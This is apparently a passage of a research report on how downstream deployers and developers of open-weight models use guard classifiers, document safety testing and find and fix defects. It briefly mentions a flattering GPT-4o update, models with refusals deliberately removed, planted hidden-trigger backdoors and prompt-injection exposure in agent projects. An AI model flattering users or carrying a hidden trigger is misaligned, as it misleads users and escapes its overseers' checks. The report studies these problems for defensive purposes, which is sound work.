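*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is IBM's unusually detailed account of a guard in use. It describes a set of small detectors for risks such as self-harm, abusive language and personal information, which can work alongside any language model. IBM used them on InstructLab, an open-source project it runs with Red Hat that fine-tunes a language model on sample texts, questions and answers submitted by the public. The detectors screened these submissions before they could be used for training.

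OneShield ran as a bot on GitHub, where contributors submitted their material. It commented on submissions that might break the project's code of conduct and stopped those submissions from merging automatically. A team of about ten people then made the decision. By the time of the paper, OneShield had checked more than 1,200 submissions, and the team had confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them, or about 100.

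This shows that the bot found real problems, but it isn't enough to calculate precision or recall, because DeLuca and colleagues don't say how many flags the team rejected or how many violations the bot missed. They conclude that the bot greatly reduced manual oversight, but they don't compare the team's hours before and after.

There are better figures for the self-harm detector, which they evaluated on a conventional test set and on material from InstructLab:

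| | Test set | InstructLab questions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.0% | 29.6% |
| Recall | 96.9% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Precision fell by two thirds because true cases were a much smaller share of the texts, even though the detector wrongly flagged a much smaller share of harmless ones. The published percentages would fit eight true cases and 19 false alarms among about 6,000 questions. If those were the actual counts, the perfect recall would be weak evidence, because a detector that catches only 69% of cases would still catch all eight about 5% of the time.

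Even a precision of 30% was probably good enough for this job, because nineteen unnecessary reviews are little work for ten people and a contributor loses only some time while waiting. It would be much worse in a chatbot that automatically blocked every flagged message, since the chatbot would turn away more than two harmless users for each one who needed a different response.

### Choices for the deployer

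InstructLab's bot handled submissions that could wait for a person to review them. In a live product the user is waiting, so the delay an output filter adds is a drawback. Little evidence on accuracy has been published, but Meta found that input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering and caused more refusals.

Developers who can read the guard's score should use their own traffic to set the threshold, but a single threshold may be too crude. OneShield's policy manager, which receives the results of all the detectors, can allow a person's name or a slightly abusive remark but block a sentence that combines a name with hate. DeLuca and colleagues give this as an example of what the design can do and don't report how much it improves accuracy.

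A system can respond to a flag with something milder than blocking. OneShield can let text through, mask part of it or block it entirely, and a company can set different rules for different countries. Masking suits a customer's bank account number, since the message may still be useful without it, but it makes less sense for instructions on building a weapon. For agents, Meta advises asking a person before an irreversible action, which has the advantage of not relying on the guard to recognise the danger.

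Deployers can use logs to improve the guard. IBM had more than 156 million records of prompts and responses from its internal systems. The OneShield team ran an early self-harm detector over them, had people check the flagged texts, and used both the correct flags and the false alarms to train a better detector. Reviewing only flagged texts reveals false alarms but not missed cases, so it helps to read a random sample of unflagged texts too. Logs also hold sensitive information. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists data privacy among the reasons companies choose open-weight models, and a company that keeps every conversation to check its guard gives up some of that benefit.

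OneShield limits delay by running its detectors at the same time, so the slowest one determines the total wait. DeLuca and colleagues report an average of 0.521 milliseconds for prompts of up to 150 tokens. That is surprisingly fast for a system whose other detectors include BERT models, so deployers would do better to time their own set-up than to rely on this figure.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Meta designed the smaller compressed version of Muse Glimmer for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and it uses about 20 GB with the vision encoder and the speed-up model. Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters would take around 6 GB even at four bits each, so the two would not fit together. Without the vision encoder and the speed-up model, Muse Glimmer needs about 17 GB, which leaves just enough room for the guard and very little for its working memory. The one-billion-parameter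 Llama Guard 3 would fit easily, but the developer would need to check how many more errors it makes. Running the guard on a server would solve the memory problem, but it would send private messages over a network, which many people run a local model to avoid.

### How many deployers use a guard

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of products built on open-weight models that use a guard. Maor's claim that many organisations are not addressing the risks of these models is plausible, but it comes from a commentary, not a survey of deployments. OneShield has typically handled thousands of requests a day inside IBM since late 2023. This is good evidence of guard use at one large company that develops its own guards, but not of use elsewhere.

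Download counts can't show how widely deployers use guard models. Hugging Face counted 136,783 downloads in a month for Meta's compressed Muse Glimmer files, but that number includes downloads by people who tried the model once and may include repeated downloads by automated systems. A company can also serve thousands of customers from one download. Download counts for Llama Guard have the same problems, and researchers often download guard models to benchmark them. Even a perfect count of installations would not show whether the guard was blocking messages, only recording them, or not being used.

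Testing products from the outside would not settle the question either. A researcher could send harmful prompts to many chatbots and count the refusals, but a refusal may come from the main model's safety training or from a filter that returns a stock message. To tell which, the researcher would usually need the deployer's configuration or logs.

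## Repository studies of what downstream developers check

Deployers' logs are mostly private, but model cards, source code and test files are often public. Several research teams have searched these public records for signs of what developers check after a model's release. The searches can show what developers wrote down or programmed, but they often miss tests that left no public record.

### Safety words on 500 model cards

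*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the team looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

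The team searched the cards for keywords in 12 categories of risk, based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 75.2% in the third row appears to be the share of cards with at least one match, and it is not the share of models that somebody had tested for safety. Some of the keywords are ordinary words. Any form of "capability" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security, so a card that advertises a model's "strong coding capabilities" would match both categories. "Ecosystem" counts as a mention of environmental impact.

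This may explain why information security (288 cards) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256) were the two most common categories, well ahead of bias (183). It would be surprising if more than half of these cards really discussed weapons of mass destruction or the knowledge behind them.

A keyword search can't separate a test result from a warning. A search for "dangerous" would match both "The model gave dangerous answers to 31 of 440 requests" and "this model may produce dangerous text", but only the first helps a deployer. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often contain only warnings, with no account of how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards failed. They don't report how many cards contain a test result.

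The team also compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords on its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. Widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI included both sparsely and extensively documented ones. The developer mattered more, and cards from Meta and Google used many more of the keywords than Qwen's. A company therefore can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has a thorough card. But all 500 models are popular, so the study can't show whether popular models are better documented than obscure ones. Longer cards will also tend to contain more keywords, whatever they are about.

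An acceptable use policy lists the purposes for which a developer forbids using its model. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the team didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share of models with one from 21.2% to about 40%. The lower figure better reflects what a deployer who reads only the card would see. Neither figure measures testing, since a developer can forbid a use without checking how the model behaves when someone tries it.

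### Safety notes on derivative models

Many of the 500 models come from large upstream developers. The cards that Han and Takahashi collected for their audit are better evidence about downstream developers, because they all belong to derivative models. Han and Takahashi used the same screening for derivatives of four small models and two larger ones. The table shows how many derivatives passed the keyword filter and how many cards got a "yes" from the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on each of four questions.

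| | Four small models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives collected | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Card describes the task | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Card describes the method | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Card names the training data | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Card has a safety note | 147 | 324 | 12 |

Only 147 of the 2,688 small derivatives, or 5.5%, had a card with a safety note. The filter's keywords included safety terms, so it probably discarded few cards with a safety note. Developers described the task about seven times as often as they mentioned safety, which suggests that many who wrote a card left safety out. Only 65 cards got a "yes" to all four questions. The share with a safety note was higher for derivatives of the two larger models, at 9.7% and 9.1%. Among the small models it ranged from 1.8% for DeepSeek's to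 11.1% for Google's Gemma.

These notes are a loose measure of safety work. Llama-3.1-8B checked whether each card documented any safety-related intent or measure, and removing safeguards could count. Abliterated, a model in the audit, got a "yes" because its maker had documented removing its refusals. CyberXP_Agent got one for a note on human oversight. Aegis-SFT-DPO has a note on content safety but lost more safety than any other Llama fine-tune in the main study. Vikhr-Instruct became safer, though it has no note. The share of small derivatives with a published safety test is therefore probably below 5.5%, perhaps far below, although Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and may have missed some notes.

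### Flagged models in public code

Source code can show whether a program takes any precautions when it loads a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI scans model files for three kinds of threat: code that runs when someone loads the file, hidden changes to a model's structure that alter its output when a trigger appears, and unsafe operations that start when the model runs. The team then searched public code for these models' names and traced other models derived from them.

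| Where the team looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. The team found it in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications, and some of the repositories also distributed it in software packages. Only four of its 24 derivatives had moved to SafeTensors, a safer file format. If the original developer replaced the risky file, the other 20 would still have to be changed separately.

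A scanner's flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, so the counts are less alarming than they look. The flagged model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. It appeared in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner's labels may be unreliable. A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, since the file may be an abandoned script or a list of options. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles the model's name while running, so the true number of users could be higher.

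### Looking for a check in the code

To find out how projects load these models, the team took 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They replaced each flagged model's name with the same placeholder, then converted each program into a graph. The points in the graph stand for things like function calls and conditions, and the lines show how data moves and which steps depend on others. The team kept only the part of each graph connected to the placeholder and used an algorithm to find the structures that recurred most often. This produced 809 patterns, of which 195 remained after the team removed those contained in larger ones.

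The patterns fell into four groups. A program may pass the model's name straight to a loading function, store it in a variable first, send it through a function that the developer wrote, or load the model only when some condition is true. A safety check would naturally go in that condition. For example, a program could load the model only if the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, matched the expected one. In the patterns the team found, the conditions were used for ordinary tasks such as choosing between models or looking for a copy already on the machine. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether the file was intact, or a step to remove unsafe content.

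Some of the 817 projects may still have had such checks. The algorithm returned only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could easily have missed a precaution that only one or two projects took. Hugging Face advises developers to fix the exact version of a model they download, which they do by supplying a text string. The team removed most strings from the graphs, so the analysis may have missed that precaution too. A company could also scan the files before its Python program starts. The study is good evidence that checks are uncommon when a model is loaded, but weaker evidence that developers never check at all.

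The team assessed actual risk more accurately by matching each flagged threat to the way a program loaded the model. A file that can run hidden code is dangerous only if the loading function allows the code to run. Of 554 relevant loading paths, 553 were exposed to the threat for which Protect AI had flagged the model. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against the threat. In another 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The remaining 20 involved unsafe operations that start when the model runs. Separately, 48 paths explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code on the user's machine.

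The team didn't run any of these programs, and loading a wrongly flagged model does no harm. The risk of leaving out a safeguard also depends on the library's default setting, which can change between versions. Even so, many of these developers could have protected themselves by changing one setting, without designing a test or prompting the model.

Some developers may not have known there was a problem. In ordinary software, tools such as npm audit and pip-audit compare a project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities and warn the developer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature. Protect AI's flag appears on the model's page, but the download functions don't show it to a developer whose program fetches the model by name. Better tools could therefore reduce this risk even if developers became no more careful, but they would do little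 about behaviour defects.

### Tests in open-source agent projects

Nguyen and colleagues excluded test files, so their study can't show what the projects tested. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined tests in 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity). The projects could use any language model, so the results are not specific to open-weight models. A project can appear in more than one row of the table.

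| Kind of test in the repository | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Many security tests examine the software around the model, so the 60.5% is less reassuring than it sounds. Browser-use, which lets a model operate a web browser, tests that its software blocks forbidden sites and removes password fields from the page data it collects. Those tests remain useful if the developer switches to another model, but they can't show whether the new model will obey a malicious instruction on a web page that the software allows.

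Other tests do depend on the model's choices. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, has tests that check whether the agent avoids destructive commands and picks the expected tools for a task. A developer who fine-tunes or replaces the model would need to run these again. Dai and colleagues recorded whether tests were present but not how well they worked. Popular projects also probably have more tests than most.

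Far fewer projects tested for prompt injection than were exposed to it. In 45 projects, the researchers found that text from an untrusted page, file or tool could influence a later action. Only eight projects had adversarial tests, so at least 37 of the 45 had none. However, 39 of the 45 had approval or authorisation controls, such as asking the user before a sensitive action, though these may have gaps that only a deliberate attack would expose. The researchers found that projects often offered several routes to the same kind of action, such as a command line, a browser and a plug-in, and didn't always apply the same controls to each.

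### Asking developers what they test

There does not appear to be a sound survey that asks downstream developers of open-weight models which safety tests they run, including unpublished ones, or why they leave tests out. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of people who build and run AI agents. It found that 74% relied on human evaluation, and its interviews helped explain why formal benchmarks were scarce.

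One reason was that regulated industries have few public examples to test on, so some teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own with experts' help. Another was that deployments differed, so a team that gave each client its own tools and local style of dialogue could not use one benchmark for all of them. Such teams tended to rely on client feedback and A/B testing, which compares two versions in live use.

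Some agents' work is also hard to check. Developers of a coding agent can test the code it writes, but developers of an AI agent that handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

The interviewees were explaining how they judge whether agents work well, not whether fine-tuned models still refuse dangerous requests, so their reasons only partly apply to refusal testing. A medical company that wants realistic test questions needs experts to write them and judge the answers, which is expensive. But public sets of harmful requests already exist, so a lack of data is a weak reason to skip a basic refusal test. Lack of time, or not knowing that harmless training data can weaken refusals, might explain it better, but nobody has good figures on how common either is.

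A useful survey would ask whether a team had compared its last fine-tuned model with the original, how many prompts the team used and what it did with the result. Someone who had tried only three offensive prompts would answer "yes" to a broad question such as "do you test for safety?" The researchers would also need to follow up with people who didn't reply at first, since developers who test carefully have more reason to answer.

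### Why a test record may be missing

A model card without test results could mean that nobody tested the model, that a company tested it and kept the results confidential, or that a developer tested it informally and never wrote up the results.

Open-source software repositories provide the strongest evidence that a test is missing, because developers normally keep automated tests with the code. If a repository has no prompt injection test, the project probably doesn't run one routinely, though someone may have tried a few attacks by hand. A blank model card on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence, because whoever tested the model may have kept the prompts and scores somewhere else.

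The interviews show that some companies test privately, and they can have good reasons not to publish the results. A hospital's test questions might contain details about patients, and a bank might not want attackers to know which requests its chatbot handles badly. A customer could ask to see the results under a confidentiality agreement, but a researcher who only counts model cards can't distinguish a hospital that tests privately from one that doesn't test.

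Informal tests can go unpublished even when no one wants to hide them. A hobbyist might try 30 harmful prompts before uploading a fine-tune, see only refusals and decide the test isn't worth mentioning. But 30 refusals are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, so the next user would have good reason to want to know how many prompts were tried.

Card counts can't separate these explanations. If t is the share of developers who test and w is the share of those who publish their results, then

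share of models with published results = t × w

Suppose 5% of derivatives had published test results. That could mean 10% of developers tested and half of them published, or 50% tested and a tenth of them published. In the first case, the main problem would be that most developers don't test. In the second, five times as many would be testing, and getting them to share results would matter more. A researcher could estimate how many developers test without publishing by contacting the makers of a random sample of models with blank model cards, though some would not reply and others might exaggerate.

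Better model cards would make it easier to tell whether a developer who reports no tests ran any. Chae and colleagues propose a template for recording whether the developer retested the model after changing it, how large the test was, who or what judged the answers, and when. For leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the options include "not tested", so a deployer would know to run that test. Anyone who published a derivative would have to update or replace the card.

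Developers would still be reporting on themselves, and one who tried five prompts could tick the same box as one who tried 5,000. The template's question about the size of the test helps with this, and Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits and verification by the hosting site. The template would only work if developers filled it in. Hugging Face's standard template already has an optional section for risks and limitations, but developers often write little in it.

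## Arguments about whether many reviewers make open models safer

Downstream developers publish few tests, but supporters of open-weight models often argue that thousands of people may use the same weights, and that one of them may notice a defect everyone else missed. This argument comes from open-source software. It holds only if outsiders find defects, somebody can fix them, and users install the fix.

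### The argument from open-source software

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. A bug that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another.

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, define a system's security by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, and its exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the source code adds no bugs, so security stays the same, but attackers can find the existing bugs more easily, so exposure rises at first. They expect security to improve later, because users can find bugs, fix them and send the fixes to a central repository that everyone updates from. With closed software, users must wait for the producer to fix bugs, which may take months, and the producer may no longer exist.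 They also expect programmers to take more care when strangers can read their code, which could improve security even if few strangers read it.

Hoepman and Jacobs acknowledge that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will read it. Their argument also assumes that different users tend to find different bugs and that users can rebuild the program from its source. They exclude embedded systems, where software is often hard to patch. Most people who download an open-weight model can't rebuild it, and nobody can push a patch to their copy, so in these respects the model is closer to the embedded systems that the argument excludes.

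### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories that day. CBS News later reported more than 70, and Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 by 3 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed during the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models.

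The signatories argue that open models let many teams discover and fix vulnerabilities, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say open-source software has already shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, a statement from one of the signatories, adds that users need to be able to understand and secure what they run. But the letter doesn't give figures on how many defects outsiders have found in open models or how long they took to fix, so its argument about safety depends mainly on the comparison with open-source software.

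Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter a few days later. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, and gave biology as an example of a field where attackers might move much faster than defenders. His word "necessarily" overstates the letter's claim, since the signatories wrote only that safety "may" depend on letting more people test models. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or tools for open ones.

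Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Such testing could show whether a particular model is dangerous, but not whether outsiders would find the remaining defects faster in an open model than in a closed one, because that depends on what happens after release.

### Objections to the comparison with software

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly. They are mainly concerned with extreme misuse, but several of their objections also apply to accidental defects.

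They accept that outsiders can help find problems. They consider open release more useful for complex safety problems than for simple bugs, because some behaviour appears only after fine-tuning or in unexpected uses, and a large, varied group is more likely to come across it. For simple bugs, they think a developer can get much of the same help by paying outsiders to report them.

Seger and colleagues' doubts are mostly about whether the defects reviewers find can be repaired. A programmer who finds a software vulnerability can usually write a patch that removes it completely. But researchers understand so little about a model's internal workings that they may not be able to locate the cause of a failure, and a fix may only make the failure less frequent. Seger and colleagues also point out that a developer can't withdraw released weights or make anyone install a better version.

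Users may not want a safer version of a model. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often limits what that person can do with it. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. These users have a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps not to report its flaws.

Fixes from different people can also be hard to combine. Seger and colleagues note that downstream developers can send patches for simple bugs back to the original developer, as they do in open-source software. This works well for a chat template, where a reviewer can read the changed lines. But if one outsider fine-tunes a model to flatter users less and another fine-tunes it to refuse more dangerous requests in Thai, each may have changed billions of weights. The original developer can average the two sets of weights, but would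 have to test the result to find out whether it kept both improvements or damaged something else.

### Replies to the objections

Reviewers can find defects in a model's weights without reading them, just as people find many software bugs by running the program. Hoepman and Jacobs note that attackers find vulnerabilities in closed software without its source code. Reviewers who have the weights can run as many prompts as their hardware allows, and can also probe and retrain the model.

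Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend outside scrutiny by pointing to computer security's long experience with it. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and someone malicious may find it anyway. Companies used to threaten researchers who reported vulnerabilities, but many now pay them. Researchers usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating the early hostility, with terms of service that forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Open weights remove part of this barrier, because a researcher who runs the model locally has no account for the developer to close.

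This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Hall and colleagues do not claim that transparency requires disclosing every detail of a system, and a developer could give researchers generous access to a hosted model. They also repeat security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it is also less effective when many users will never install the fix, because publication helps attackers exploit the unpatched copies.

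Outsiders can partly overcome the difficulty of combining fixes by sending the upstream developer the prompts that failed, along with examples of better answers, for use in the next round of training. Such a contribution is closer to a good bug report than to a patch. It is still valuable, but it leaves the repair to one organisation, which was the weakness that Hoepman and Jacobs saw in closed software.

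The difficulty of withdrawing bad versions separates open-weight models from open-source software less than it first appears. Seger and colleagues themselves say that downstream users of open-source software fail to install patches more often than not. Central control also carries a risk, because OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users through the same kind of update that later removed it. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can test a new version for a month before switching.

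### What training data and code add

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines fully transparent models, such as Ai2's OLMo and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5. Their developers release the weights, all or most of the training data, and the code used to process the data and train the model. If missing information were the main problem with open weights, these models should come much closer to open-source software.

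People write an open model's code for other people to read, and Zingg and colleagues accept that it benefits from having many reviewers. Reviewers can find a malicious loading script or a mistake in how the developer selected the training data. They can also search the data for benchmark questions, whose presence would make the model's scores on those benchmarks misleading.

The data is much harder to review. It is too large for people to read, and Zingg and colleagues argue that even automated tools can't examine it deeply enough to find vulnerabilities effectively. Researchers also can't reliably trace an answer back to the examples that caused it. A reviewer who discovered that a model gives bad advice about insulin could search the data for insulin, but might find thousands of documents and be unable to tell which ones were responsible.

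Reviewers can't easily confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. For some software, they can rebuild the program and check that the result is identical to the released file. But training a large model again is very expensive, and it normally produces different weights even from the same data and code. Existing methods for verifying training work for models of about a billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

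Zingg and colleagues are equally doubtful about repair. Fine-tuning can leave a vulnerability in place or just hide it, so they consider retraining from scratch the only way to be certain of removing it. This standard is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker will keep looking for, but too strict for many accidental defects. If further training reduced a model's bad medical advice from 5% of answers to 0.5%, patients would benefit even though the defect remained.

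Who suffers from a defect depends on the kind of defect. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model, the victims are other people, and the criminal has no reason to update. But if a shop's chatbot invents refund policies, the shop loses money and wants the fix. For accidental defects like this, users' incentives to update are much closer to those of ordinary software users.

### The chance that someone finds a defect

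Linus's law depends on how reviewers differ as well as on how many there are. Suppose k people examine a model, and each has a probability q of finding a particular defect, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

D = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each reviewer has a 2% chance of finding the defect (q), ten reviewers have an 18% chance of finding it and 100 have about an 87% chance. This is the best case for openness, because no single reviewer has to be good at finding the defect.

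If all 100 reviewers run the same benchmark and it leaves out the requests that trigger the defect, their chance of finding it is zero, as it would be for 10,000 reviewers. If 90 run that benchmark and the other ten work independently, the chance is 18%, the same as for those ten alone.

Less extreme overlap in what reviewers miss also reduces the number of defects they find. Suppose reviewers' usual methods can't detect half of all defects but give each reviewer a 4% chance of finding each of the others. A reviewer's average chance of finding a defect is still 2%, but 100 reviewers would find only about 49% of defects, and no number of reviewers could find more than 50%. Someone who knew only the average would expect 100 reviewers to find 87%.

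Reviewers' tests may overlap. Many researchers test models with the same few sets of harmful requests, because established benchmarks make results comparable. Seger and colleagues report that OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions in an early trial that offered prizes for reporting safety problems in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that these seemed to reveal little that its internal testers hadn't already noticed. The internal testers may have been very thorough, or the outsiders may have tried the same things. Downstream developers' tests should vary more, because a bank and a hospital ask different questions, but there is little evidence in the repository studies that many of these developers run adversarial tests.

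Having many reviewers also helps less if those who find a defect keep it private. If only a quarter of finders report it, q effectively falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance that the upstream developer hears about it from at least one of 100 independent reviewers falls from 87% to 39%.

### Packaging, common and rare defects

The calculated chance of discovery differs greatly between defects. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the packaging defect affects one software set-up in ten, and each reviewer tries one set-up. The common behaviour defect affects one prompt in 20, and each reviewer tries 60 prompts. The rare behaviour defect affects one prompt in 100,000, and each reviewer tries 300. The last column gives the chance of discovery when all 100 reviewers use the same set-up or the same prompts, calculated without knowing whether these reveal the defect.

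| Defect | One reviewer | 100 independent reviewers | 100 reviewers with the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 10% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| Common behaviour | 95% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Rare behaviour | 0.3% | 26% | 0.3% |

Having many reviewers helps most with packaging defects, because users run the same model with different programs, settings and hardware, and so test different things. The main obstacle is getting users to report the defects. A user who gets poor answers because of a broken template may blame the model and download another one.

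One careful reviewer would probably be enough to find a common behaviour defect, so a crowd adds little to discovery. Outsiders can still help by showing that the defect occurs in different products, or by persuading a reluctant developer that it is a defect. Many people saw GPT-4o's flattery, but each might have taken it for friendliness. Once a defect is recognised, progress depends on repair, where open weights have less of an advantage.

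Finding rare defects takes many reviewers who try different prompts. With 1,000 independent reviewers, the chance of finding the rare defect in the table rises to 95%. Repeating the same prompts would help only if the failure came from randomness in how the model picks its words, not from an unusual request. Even then, a developer who received a single strange answer might be unable to reproduce it. A shared collection of failing prompts could help by letting others build on a report that means little by itself.

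If someone has planted a defect behind a hidden trigger, a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of finding it, so adding more reviewers barely helps.

### Which premises carry over from software

Some of the argument that many reviewers make software safer also applies to open-weight models. Outsiders can examine a model without the developer's permission, and independent reviewers will find more defects than a single team could. They can also read and repair the files around the weights much as they would any other code. But the argument also assumes that whoever finds a bug can usually fix it, which doesn't hold for defects in a model's behaviour. Publishing the training data and code only partly solves this problem.

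The number of reviewers has to be measured, and downloads are a poor substitute because most people who download a model want to use it, not look for faults. Potential reviewers are also spread over millions of repositories. Anyone who uses Muse Glimmer could notice a defect in the model itself, but a defect introduced during someone's fine-tuning affects only that version and its descendants. If 12 people have downloaded that version, each would need about a 16% chance of finding the defect for the group to match the 87% chance that 100 reviewers have at 2% each.

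Researchers could measure how independent reviewers are by having separate teams test the same model and compare their findings. Suppose two teams find 20 defects each, with ten in common. If they worked independently and all defects were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. They have found 30 between them, so about ten would remain. If the teams used the same benchmark, they might have 18 defects in common, and the estimate would fall to about 22. They would then appear to have found nearly every defect, when they might have missed the same ones. The teams would therefore have to choose their methods separately.

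Even good data on discovery would not show how long a known defect takes to repair or how many users then install the fix. Differences in incentives and update systems suggest that open-weight models will often be repaired and updated more slowly than software, but measuring the difference requires dated records of real defects.

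## How quickly defects are found and fixed in software and in models

Software developers have kept dated records of security defects for decades. Public databases list which versions of a package contain a vulnerability, when someone disclosed it and which version first fixed it, so researchers can measure much of the time between a defect's introduction and its fix. Open-weight models have detailed file histories but few such records of defects.

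### How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, took about two years to find and less than a week to fix. OpenSSL is an open-source library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. Starting with the version released in March 2012, anyone could send a server a short message but claim it was long. The server would reply with the message plus whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, and the team released a fix on 7 April. Many servers were still running the old version months later.

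Heartbleed may not be typical. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a broader measure in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They checked the software packages imported by 52 open-source language-model projects on GitHub against a database run by the security company Snyk and found 890 vulnerabilities. For half of these, more than 56.2 months (nearly five years) passed between the first affected release and public disclosure. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of Python packages in general that found a median of 39 months.

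Both figures probably overstate how long discovery took. They end at disclosure, and developers had already fixed 68.9% of the 890 vulnerabilities by then, so someone must have found those earlier. The starting dates may also be too early. If an advisory lists every version before the fix as affected, the package's first release looks like the source of the flaw even if a developer introduced it years later. However, the data leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, some of which may be very old. The exact medians are therefore uncertain, but discovery often seems to take years.

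Liu and colleagues suggest that vulnerabilities last longer in the packages used by language-model projects because fewer people examine those packages. This is plausible, but their data is weak evidence for it. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the vulnerabilities. All three are widely used, and Django is a general tool for building websites, as Ansible is for managing servers. The gap between 56 and 39 months may reflect which packages are in the sample.

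Even popular code may have few reviewers. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant at a July 2025 summit on software supply chains answered Linus's law by saying that nobody is really looking at the code. The 12 participants, from six US government agencies, were discussing malicious changes to open-source projects, such as the backdoor that an attacker added to XZ Utils after spending years gaining the maintainer's trust. The remark is one anonymous person's opinion, and it must be an exaggeration, since people do find and report vulnerabilities. But it fairly describes the two years in which the faulty lines in OpenSSL went unnoticed.

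### From disclosure to a fixed version

Vulnerabilities take much less time to fix than to find. Developers fixed 68.9% of vulnerabilities before disclosure and another 28% afterwards. The median delay for those later fixes was 25 days, or 15 days for critical vulnerabilities. The remaining 3.1% had no fix. One would expect developers to fix most flaws before disclosure if researchers usually tell them privately first. In the earlier study of Python packages, developers fixed about 41% of vulnerabilities only after disclosure.

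The 25-day median may depend heavily on one project. Liu and colleagues note that a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities. Their percentages imply about 250 late fixes, about 115 of them for low-severity vulnerabilities. If most of those 115 came from the TensorFlow release, that release accounts for nearly half of the late fixes, and users of other projects could wait a much shorter or longer time.

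Popular packages were also more likely to have a fix. The median GitHub star count was 63,144 for packages with fixed vulnerabilities and 13,079 for those with unfixed ones. This fits the idea that a large community helps fix vulnerabilities, although popular projects also tend to have more paid developers.

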